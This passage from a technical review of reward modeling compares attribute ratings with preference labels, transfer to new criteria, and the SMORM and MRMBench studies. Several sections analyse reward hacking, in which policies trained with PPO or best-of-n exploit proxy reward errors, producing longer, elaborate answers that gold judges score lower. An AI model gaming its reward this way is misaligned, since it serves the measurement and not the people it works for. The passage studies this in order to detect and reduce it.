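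*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* trained 40 base models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on each kind of label. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%, so the choice of base model can matter more than the choice of label. The rating models also used some preference labels, because the researchers did not take a plain mean of the five attributes but searched for the weights that best predicted the preferences in the HelpSteer2-Preference validation set. They allowed one attribute, presumably verbosity, to count against an answer. Each of the five weights had 21 possible values, so the search covered about four million combinations, while the validation set had only 352 pairs.

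### Nineteen attributes, five attributes and preference pairs

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained to produce a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A frozen language model reads the prompt and answer. A small network then turns random numbers into a set of attribute scores by removing noise in ten steps. The network does this 32 times, and the average is the reward.

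One experiment compared a reward model trained on 19 attributes with one trained on five. The 19-attribute model scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2, and the five-attribute model scored 54.6. This benchmark, a successor to RewardBench, usually asks the model to pick the best of four answers. The training sets were similar in size, at 284,000 and 240,000 examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining attribute labels from several sources gives the model more informative signals.

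The gain cannot be attributed to the number of attributes, because the training data also differed. The five-attribute data came entirely from UltraFeedback, while the 19-attribute data came from the mixture used for ArmoRM, which also includes safety and programming examples. RewardBench 2 tests safety, mathematics and factuality, so broader training text could produce the same gain with fewer attributes. The researchers had also tuned the model's settings on RewardBench 2 using the 19-attribute version.

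The frozen language model came from an existing reward model, whose original single-score head reached 62.9 on RewardBench 2. The 19-attribute version scored one point higher than that head, and the five-attribute version scored more than eight points lower. Most of the gap between the two versions therefore arises because the five-attribute version failed to use what the frozen model already represented.

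Wang and colleagues also compared attributes with preferences. The table gives the average of six scores from five benchmarks, along with two scores for recognising objectively correct answers.

| Training data | Average | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 569,000 examples, 19 attributes | 66.2 | 63.8 | 58.6 |
| 284,000 examples, 19 attributes | 65.1 | 63.2 | 56.8 |
| 273,000 preference pairs | 65.8 | 62.5 | 57.1 |

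With similar numbers of training examples, the preference-trained model did slightly better. But each preference pair contains two answers, so that model was trained on about 546,000 answers, nearly twice as many as the smaller attribute-trained model. The pairs also came from a different source, the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model.

The researchers suggest that attributes are better for judging correctness. This held on both benchmarks with the full attribute data, but only on PPE Correctness with half the data. The type of head had a larger effect than any of these label choices. ArmoRM, trained on the same attribute data with an ordinary linear head and gating layer, averaged 62.3, almost four points below the diffusion version.

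### Number, fineness, amount and source

The most informative comparisons for each factor are below, in points out of 100. The summary figures measure the quality of a policy's output and the others measure a reward model's accuracy, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Factor | Change | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | one rating to three, summaries | rater, scale, number of pairs | 0.0 |
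| Number of criteria | helpfulness to five attributes | answers, annotators, base model | −0.6 |
| Fineness | ratings to sentence and key-fact checks, summaries | criteria, rater, number of pairs | +7.3 |
| Fineness | adding preference strength | answers, annotators, base model | +1.2 |
| Amount | 13,000 to 92,000 pairs, summaries | type of feedback, base model | +2.8 |
| Amount | 284,000 to 569,000 rated examples | attributes, mix of sources | +1.1 |
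| Source | edited clinical summaries to FeedSum | number of pairs, base model | +7.8 |

For summaries, how detailed the labels were mattered more than the amount of data. Fine-grained feedback on only 5,000 pairs gave an average of 0.702, compared with 0.662 for coarse ratings on 92,000 pairs. Adding pairs helped less as the dataset grew, and doubling it from 46,000 to 92,000 pairs added just 0.005.

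Human feedback was even more efficient. About 1,000 pairs based on people's fine-grained judgements raised the average from 0.632 to 0.666, a slightly larger gain than 92,000 pairs based on a language model's coarse ratings produced. A developer with a small budget for human labels might therefore get better results by having people check a few summaries closely than by collecting many overall ratings from a model.

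The sources compared in the table also differed in their criteria. A language model had made the clinical pairs by damaging good summaries, and the labels covered only faithfulness. Training on 5,000 of these pairs lowered the average below the untrained model's, to 0.624. Song and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small and too focused on clinical text. The same number of FeedSum pairs worked well, so size alone cannot explain the failure. The narrow subject may be responsible, or the artificial errors may have been too unlike the model's own mistakes.

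## Whether training on several criteria generalises

Most of the experiments so far tested a reward model on the criteria it was trained on, usually with similar text. A developer also needs to know how well the model works on criteria that nobody labelled, on prompts or documents from another source, and on the outputs of a policy trained against its scores. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others, since a model could apply a new criterion correctly to ordinary answers but still be easy for a policy to exploit.

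### Criteria outside the training data

Each of UniEval's four specialists learned one criterion from spoiled summaries. Zhong and colleagues then tested each specialist on all four criteria. The table shows the rank correlation between the specialists' scores and experts' ratings on SummEval, with each specialist's own criterion in bold.

| Trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
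|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.546** | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | **0.472** | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | **0.433** | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | **0.463** |

The specialists averaged 0.48 on their own criteria and 0.32 on the others. Leaving out coherence and relevance, whose training examples both contain foreign sentences, lowers the average on the others to 0.29. This is still above ROUGE-1's average of 0.19.

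Some of this apparent transfer comes from the correlation between the experts' ratings on different criteria. If their ratings on two criteria had a correlation of 0.4, a specialist whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings on its own criterion would reach about 0.2 on the other without having learned anything about it.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The coherence specialist scored 0.337 on consistency, but the consistency specialist scored only 0.176 on coherence. In the test on chatbot replies, the engagingness specialist scored 0.431 on groundedness, while the groundedness specialist scored 0.318 on engagingness and only 0.117 on coherence. A developer who cares about one criterion therefore cannot rely on training on a related one to cover it.

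#### A new question and a new task

UniEval is given each criterion as a question, so it can score criteria it was not trained on. Zhong and colleagues tested the version trained on four dialogue criteria with a new question, "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.468 with human ratings of understandability, compared with 0.327 for the best version of USR, an earlier set of dialogue metrics. The advantage was smaller with Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line (0.380 against 0.326).

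UniEval succeeded in scoring understandability, an unlabelled criterion, but understandability is close to naturalness and coherence, which it had already learned. USR also uses different models and training, so comparing it with UniEval cannot show whether learning four criteria helped. A better test would also use the understandability question with each model trained on a single criterion.

The second experiment has a more useful comparison. The task was data-to-text generation, in which a system turns facts about a hotel or restaurant into a sentence. The researchers tested UniEval before and after training it on the four summary criteria. They also tested BARTScore, an earlier metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the text.

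| Metric | Naturalness, restaurants | Naturalness, hotels | Informativeness, restaurants | Informativeness, hotels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.289 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 0.235 | 0.263 |
| UniEval before summary training | 0.348 | 0.310 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.255 |
| UniEval after summary training | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.225 | 0.249 | 0.282 |

Learning the summary criteria raised the average by only 0.027, so most of UniEval's ability on this task came from its preliminary yes/no tasks. Nearly all of the gain was in informativeness, which resembles the relevance criterion for summaries. Naturalness hardly changed, even though the summary criteria include fluency. Training on relevance alone might therefore have improved the model just as much as training on all four criteria.

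#### Criteria that people write

A harder test lets people write any criterion they like. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each comparison has a prompt, two outputs and a written criterion. Three annotators decided which output was better by that criterion, or whether the outputs were tied.

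The training data contains about 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. For the second kind, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one of the outputs in an existing pair, and three other models checked the result. The reward model takes the criterion, prompt and output as input, gives one score, and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The researchers trained the same base model on different parts of this data. The table shows accuracy when the model can also declare a tie.

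| Training data | All pairs | Pairs with a criterion | Accuracy on text | Accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences only | 248,000 | 0 | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Text | 74,000 | 24,000 | 74.3% | 57.1% |
| Questions about images | 161,000 | 28,000 | 74.5% | 58.8% |
| Image and video generation | 82,000 | 17,000 | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Everything | 317,000 | 69,000 | 75.3% | 65.4% |

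Without the criterion pairs, accuracy on text was about 20 points lower than with the full data. The smaller number of pairs cannot explain this, because the text-only version was trained on less than a third as many pairs and scored 74.3%. A model trained on ordinary preferences learns what people usually like, which does not help when the criterion is something else.

The third row is the best evidence of transfer. The model trained on pairs with an image in the prompt and text as the output did as well on text-only tasks as the version trained on text-only tasks. Training on criterion pairs for generated images did not have this benefit for text. Learning to apply a written criterion seems to transfer more easily to new kinds of prompt than to new kinds of output.

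The experiment varied whether the model saw written criteria, not how many different ones it saw, so it cannot show how much variety is necessary. Some of the annotators' criteria probably resemble the ones GPT-4o wrote, and accuracy on unfamiliar criteria could be lower. GPT-4o also reached this level without the special training, scoring 78.2% on text when used as a judge.

#### Opposite preferences

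Training on one criterion can reduce performance on another when the two conflict. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained policies, not reward models, on multiple-choice dilemmas. Each prompt states a preference, such as taking or avoiding risks, and the policy has to choose an option that matches it. The table shows accuracy after ordinary supervised training on one side of each conflict or on both.

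| Model | Training | First preference | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| | first preference only | 85.3% | 35.3% |
| | both | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 57.9% | 74.1% |
| | first preference only | 70.4% | 58.7% |
| | both | 52.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 48.3% | 55.5% |
| | first preference only | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| | both | 90.1% | 83.1% |

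Training on one preference made both Qwen models worse at the opposite one. A likely reason is that a policy trained this way can choose correctly without using the stated preference, for example because the cautious option is always wrong. A reward model that sees only one criterion in its input could learn to ignore that criterion in the same way. However, the Llama model improved on both preferences, so training on one does not always harm the other.

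Training on both preferences solved the problem for two of the models but left Qwen2.5 7B worse on both sides than before training. The researchers then put the two sides of each dilemma into the same training step, a method they call preference-paired fine-tuning. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on the two sides to 77.5% and 72.4%. How a developer mixes conflicting criteria can therefore matter as much as including them all.

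#### How far a new criterion is from the old ones

The same paper gives a bound that helps explain when transfer should work. It represents each preference as a point in space, so that similar preferences lie close together:

$$\max_{p} R(p) \;\le\; \max_{i} \hat R(p_i) + L\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R(p)$ is the expected loss on preference $p$, which may be new, and $\hat R(p_i)$ is the measured loss on one of the $M$ trained preferences, each of which has $n$ examples. The largest distance from any preference of interest to its nearest trained preference is $\varepsilon$, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with distance. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$.

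Suppose a model has learned ten preferences from 1,000 examples each, and its highest loss on them is 0.10. With $L = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, its loss on a new preference is at most $0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45$. Halving the distance $\varepsilon$ lowers this bound to 0.30. More examples of the same ten preferences would reduce only the last term.

Training on more criteria helps by leaving smaller gaps between them, but the number needed grows quickly. Halving the gaps takes roughly twice as many criteria if they differ along one dimension, eight times as many along three, and about a thousand times as many along ten. Four or five criteria can cover qualities similar to naturalness and coherence, probably including understandability, but not everything a reader might ask for.

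The bound also depends on a strong assumption, which limits how much the loss on a given answer changes when the preference changes. But a new preference may also change which answer is right, as happens in the dilemmas, so the bound is most doubtful when preferences conflict.

### New sources of data

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SMORM, which trains a preference head and rating heads on one network, is also more accurate on data from other sources. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on preferences from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers. They also trained SMORM on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings, but tested only its preference head.

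The table includes two alternatives that need no attribute ratings. One combines three preference models trained with different random seeds, and the other, GRM, adds a text-generation loss to the preference loss. The HHH-Alignment benchmark tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains multi-turn conversations.

| Preference pairs | Reward model | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
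|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Preferences only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| | Three preference models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| | GRM | 73.8% | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| | SMORM | 76.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Preferences only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| | Three preference models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| | GRM | 71.3% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| | SMORM | 72.9% | 77.4% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 pairs, SMORM beat the ordinary preference model by 3.9 points on data from the same source and by 9.8 points on HHH-Alignment. The larger gain on HHH-Alignment is only weak evidence that extra criteria help most on unfamiliar data, because GRM gained 6.2 points there without extra criteria. On MT-Bench, SMORM was no better than GRM with the larger dataset and only 0.2 points better with the smaller one.

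Part of SMORM's remaining advantage may come from HelpSteer2's additional prompts and answers rather than from its criteria. Training the same network on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings alone would show how much each contributes.

In the FeedSum summarisation experiments, the results for the clinical pairs suggest that a change of source can do harm. These pairs were labelled only for faithfulness, so the results cannot show whether training on more criteria would have prevented the harm.

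#### Attribute scores when the style changes

A head is named after the labels it was trained on, but its scores may follow something else on new data. RM-Bench can test this because some of its pairs have a detailed correct answer and a brief wrong one, while others have the reverse. The table shows how much higher Zhang and colleagues' models scored the correct answer than the wrong one, in normalised units, before and after joint training with preferences.

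| Attribute | Correct answer is detailed: ratings only | Joint | Correct answer is brief: ratings only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.28 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.56 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Style badly skewed the scores of the model trained only on ratings. Its correctness head scored the brief answer higher than the detailed one, even when the brief answer was wrong, while its coherence head scored the detailed answer higher. After joint training, the helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads all scored the correct answer higher on average, whether it was brief or detailed.

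A detailed answer should score higher for verbosity than a brief one, but after joint training the verbosity head scored it 0.30 lower in the first set of pairs and 0.33 lower in the second. Unless the published figures have the wrong sign, the head had come to give higher scores to brief answers, whether or not they were correct. A developer who later subtracted its score to discourage long answers would encourage them instead.

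The average of the five heads' scores could still help rank answers. But attribute scores are often valuable because a developer can inspect and reweight them, which only works if each score keeps its meaning on new data.

### Criteria in a reward model's features

A reward model trained only on overall preferences may already represent several criteria, in which case it has less to learn from additional labels. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for these criteria with a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to predict an answer's rating on a criterion from the model's feature vector for that answer. High accuracy suggests that the features contain information about the criterion, whether or not the model's final score uses it.

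The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the ratings for the other five criteria come from the original HelpSteer. The easy version of the test has two categories per criterion and the hard version has three. The table compares GPM, a reward model trained on a large set of preferences, with the benchmark's baseline for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The last column gives the range across all 16 models in the main results.

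| Criterion, hard version | Baseline | GPM | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75.6% | 87.3% | 45.5–87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 64.1% | 71.8% | 55.7–72.8% |
| Correctness | 46.5% | 51.5% | 27.2–51.5% |
| Coherence | 67.6% | 68.6% | 17.9–72.6% |
| Complexity | 56.1% | 59.6% | 38.2–61.3% |
| Verbosity | 61.9% | 63.0% | 46.0–66.6% |

Harmlessness was the easiest criterion to recover from most models, and correctness was usually the hardest. GPM beat the baseline by 11.7 points on harmlessness but only 5.0 on correctness. No model ranked near the top on every criterion. If the same pattern holds for summaries, a model would learn relatively little about faithfulness from overall preferences, so separate labels would be most useful for that criterion.

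The accuracies need careful reading, especially in the easy version. Five reward models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. A classifier would get these scores if it gave every answer the same label and that label was correct 90.9% or 82.2% of the time. Huo and colleagues merged rating categories to make the labels more balanced, but the repeated scores suggest that some imbalance remained. The harmlessness results are more convincing because accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%.

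Probing can find information that barely affects the reward, because a network's features might distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even when its preference head gives that distinction almost no weight. The researchers therefore checked whether the probe results predicted the quality of policies. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used PPO to train a policy on each. For every criterion, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often a judge preferred the policy's answers on that criterion.

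In this design, a correlation across ten models cannot show whether a probe predicts its own criterion specifically, because more training data probably improved the reward models on most criteria at once. Harmlessness accuracy might have predicted coherent answers just as well as harmless ones. A stronger test would check whether each probe predicts its own criterion better than it predicts the other five.

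### Outputs of a policy trained against the reward

Optimisation is the hardest test of whether a reward model generalises, because it favours outputs that the model overrates. Training on several criteria could make such outputs harder to find. A long, empty answer might get a high score from a preference model, but it should get low ratings for correctness and helpfulness.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with prompts from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward model. The preference data came from Skywork, a set of 80,000 comparisons, and the ratings from the HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in it. The policy, Gemma 2B, then trained with PPO on 20,000 Unified-Feedback prompts, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. For best-of-$n$, the researchers took 1,000 other prompts and raised $n$ from 1 to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5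 nats:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} = \log 405 - \frac{404}{405} \approx 5.0$$

A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, scored the results. Researchers call such a model a gold reward model, and the reward model used to optimise the policy a proxy. If the proxy's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the proxy.

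| Proxy reward | Gold score during PPO | Gold score as $n$ increased |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, with heads for quality and length | fell | rose modestly |
| GRM | rose | fell |
| Separate preference and rating models, averaged | rose steadily | rose steadily, but stayed below the preference model alone |
| SMORM | best result | best result |

The paper shows these scores as curves, so the direction of each result is clearer than its size. ODIN separates quality from length, but that did not prevent hacking during PPO, so a policy can exploit weaknesses other than length. A reward model with only topic, length and quality objectives might also have such weaknesses.

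SMORM's preference head did about as well alone as when averaged with the rating heads. The benefit therefore came mostly through the shared network, not from adding the attribute scores to the reward. But SMORM was trained on more labels than the ordinary preference model, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from having several criteria.

The results also depended on the base model. When the researchers repeated the test with reward models based on Mistral 7B, neither the ordinary preference model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking. SMORM still had the highest gold scores, but the other two models did not need extra criteria to avoid a collapse.

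#### When a weak rating model makes selection worse

Adding a separate rating model made best-of-$n$ selection worse than using the preference model alone. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If scores and true quality follow a normal distribution, the average quality of the selected answer is

$$\text{quality of the selected answer} = \rho \times m_n$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and $m_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ random draws. For 405 answers, $m_n$ is about 3 standard deviations.

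Suppose the preference model has a correlation of 0.6 with quality and the rating model 0.2, with independent errors. The average of their standardised scores has a correlation of

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.2}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + 0.6 \times 0.2)}} \approx 0.53$$

The selected answer would then be 1.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for the preference model alone. A rating model with a correlation of 0.4 would raise the combined correlation to 0.64 and improve the selection. The break-even correlation in this example is about 0.33, so the rating model can be much weaker than the preference model and still help. Below that, it would make the selection worse, though giving it less weight would reduce the harm.

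The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same for the highest-scoring answers. Reward hacking breaks this assumption, so a weak rating model could still help if it caught the preference model's worst mistakes. In this best-of-$n$ test, it did not catch enough of them to help.

#### What changed in the answers

Zhang and colleagues scored the policies' answers on HelpSteer2's five attributes during training. When the ordinary preference model supplied the reward, scores for complexity and verbosity rose while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. All five scores rose when SMORM's preference head was used instead.

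The first result plausibly shows reward hacking, since the answers became longer and more elaborate without becoming more useful. The second is weaker evidence because SMORM's own rating heads produced the attribute scores. These heads use the same features as the preference head, whose score the policy was trained to maximise, so an answer that exploited an error in those features could get high scores from both types of head.

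### How far to trust a reward model as the judge

A gold reward model can score thousands of outputs more cheaply than people can, but it can't fully replace them. It was trained on overall comparisons, as the proxies were, and may also give higher scores to long or confident answers. If it does, a policy that learned to write such answers would raise both scores.

A falling gold score is therefore more informative than a rising one. If the proxy and gold scores both rise, the answers may be better, or the two models may share a fault. The evidence that ODIN and GRM sometimes failed is stronger than the evidence that SMORM's answers kept improving.

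The judge was trained on the dataset that supplied the test prompts, which should help it judge ordinary answers to them. But PPO had no drift penalty, so the policy could learn to give answers very different from those in the dataset. The judge could therefore be least reliable on the strange outputs that the test is meant to detect.

In some experiments, the judge and proxy overlap more because Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on 20,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, the judge's training data. During PPO, the gold score rose slowly and then fell with the ordinary preference model, but kept rising with SMORM. The proxy and judge could have learned the same labelling errors, so the Skywork experiment is the better test. Its Mistral version has a different overlap, since the judge is also a Mistral 7B model.

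In a second evaluation, GPT-4o compared policies' answers to 500 prompts from Unified-Feedback. The policies had been trained with reward models that were trained on the same dataset.

| Preference and rating data | SMORM against | SMORM wins | Ties | SMORM loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | preferences only | 75.7% | 0.5% | 23.8% |
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | GRM | 69.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
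| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | preferences only | 71.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | GRM | 65.7% | 0.7% | 33.6% |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so these differences are large. They also show that SMORM's advantage does not depend on one judge. However, none of the prompts came from a new source, and GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. Having people compare answers of similar length would give clearer evidence.

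### The theorem about SMORM's robustness

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM's preference head works well without the rating heads. For any output, it says that the average predicted attribute score cannot fall too far below the preference score:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

Here $r_S$ is the preference score, $r_k$ is the predicted score for attribute $k$, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, an output with a preference score of 6 must have an average attribute score of at least 2.

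The proof relies on both kinds of head being linear functions of the same features. It first rescales the features so that the differences between preferred and rejected answers vary equally in every direction. It then splits each rating head into a part that points the same way as the preference head and a remainder, $E$. The parallel part contributes $c\,r_S$. The remainder can lower the attribute score, but by no more than

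$$\varepsilon = \frac{B}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,\lVert E \rVert$$

where $B$ is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the feature differences in any direction before rescaling.

#### When the bound says nothing

If $c$ is zero, the bound is $-\varepsilon$ however high the preference score is. The theorem's assumptions allow this because they require only that the total relationship between ratings and preferences is not negative. Some attributes can also be negatively related to preferences, as long as the others offset them.

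A large $\varepsilon$ makes the bound useless even when $c$ is positive. With a maximum feature length of 10, a smallest variance of 0.01 and a remainder of 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is $10/0.1 \times 0.5 = 50$. The appendix divides this by the number of attributes, but with five attributes the result is still 10, and the rating scale spans only 4 points. Very small variances are likely in practice because, as the paper notes, language models' feature vectors have more dimensions than the data needs, which leaves some directions with almost no variation.

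The bound is tightest when $E$ is zero. In that case, every rating head is a multiple of the preference head and the attributes contain no separate information. The bound weakens as the attributes add more information beyond the overall preference.

#### What the bound would not prove

Even a tight bound applies only to the model's predictions, not to the output's true quality. Suppose a policy finds a nonsensical answer with a preference score of 6. By the theorem, its predicted attribute average is at least 2, so the rating heads partly share the preference head's mistake. Reward hacking would be easier to detect if the rating heads could score an answer low when the preference head scores it high.

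A higher preference score also guarantees only a higher minimum for the attribute average. With the same constants, an output with a preference score of 6 has an attribute average of at least 2, and an output with a score of 4 has an average of at least 1. Their actual averages could be 2 and 3, so the output with the lower preference score could have the better attributes.

The proof does not depend on joint training either. It treats the features as fixed and finds the best linear heads for them, so it would also apply to rating heads that a developer added to a frozen preference model, as in ArmoRM. It also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with squared error on the grounds that both produce heads pointing in the same direction, which is true only for some distributions of features.

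The theorem could help explain why the preference head performed about as well alone as with the rating heads, because it describes conditions under which their scores rise together. It does not explain why either should resist exploitation; the evidence for SMORM's robustness comes from the experiments.

### Criteria as a warning during training

Attribute labels can also help a developer decide when not to trust a reward. Huo and colleagues grouped the features of rated answers into clusters for each of MRMBench's six criteria. During PPO, they measured the distance from each new answer's features to the nearest cluster centre and left the answer out of the policy update if that distance exceeded a threshold. The reward model had learned only from overall preferences and needed no retraining.

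In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy, this raised the trained policy's win rate against its starting model from 57.3% to 62.5%. Leaving out the same number of answers at random lowered the win rate to 54.3%, so the result depended on which answers were left out. Each win rate comes from one training run, although the researchers did several runs and used other measures to compare them.

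The improvement may not come from the criteria. Five of the six sets of clusters came from HelpSteer answers, and a large distance from all of them may mainly show that an answer is unlike normal text. Clusters made from the same answers without any ratings might detect unfamiliar outputs just as well, and developers would then not need to collect labels for each criterion.
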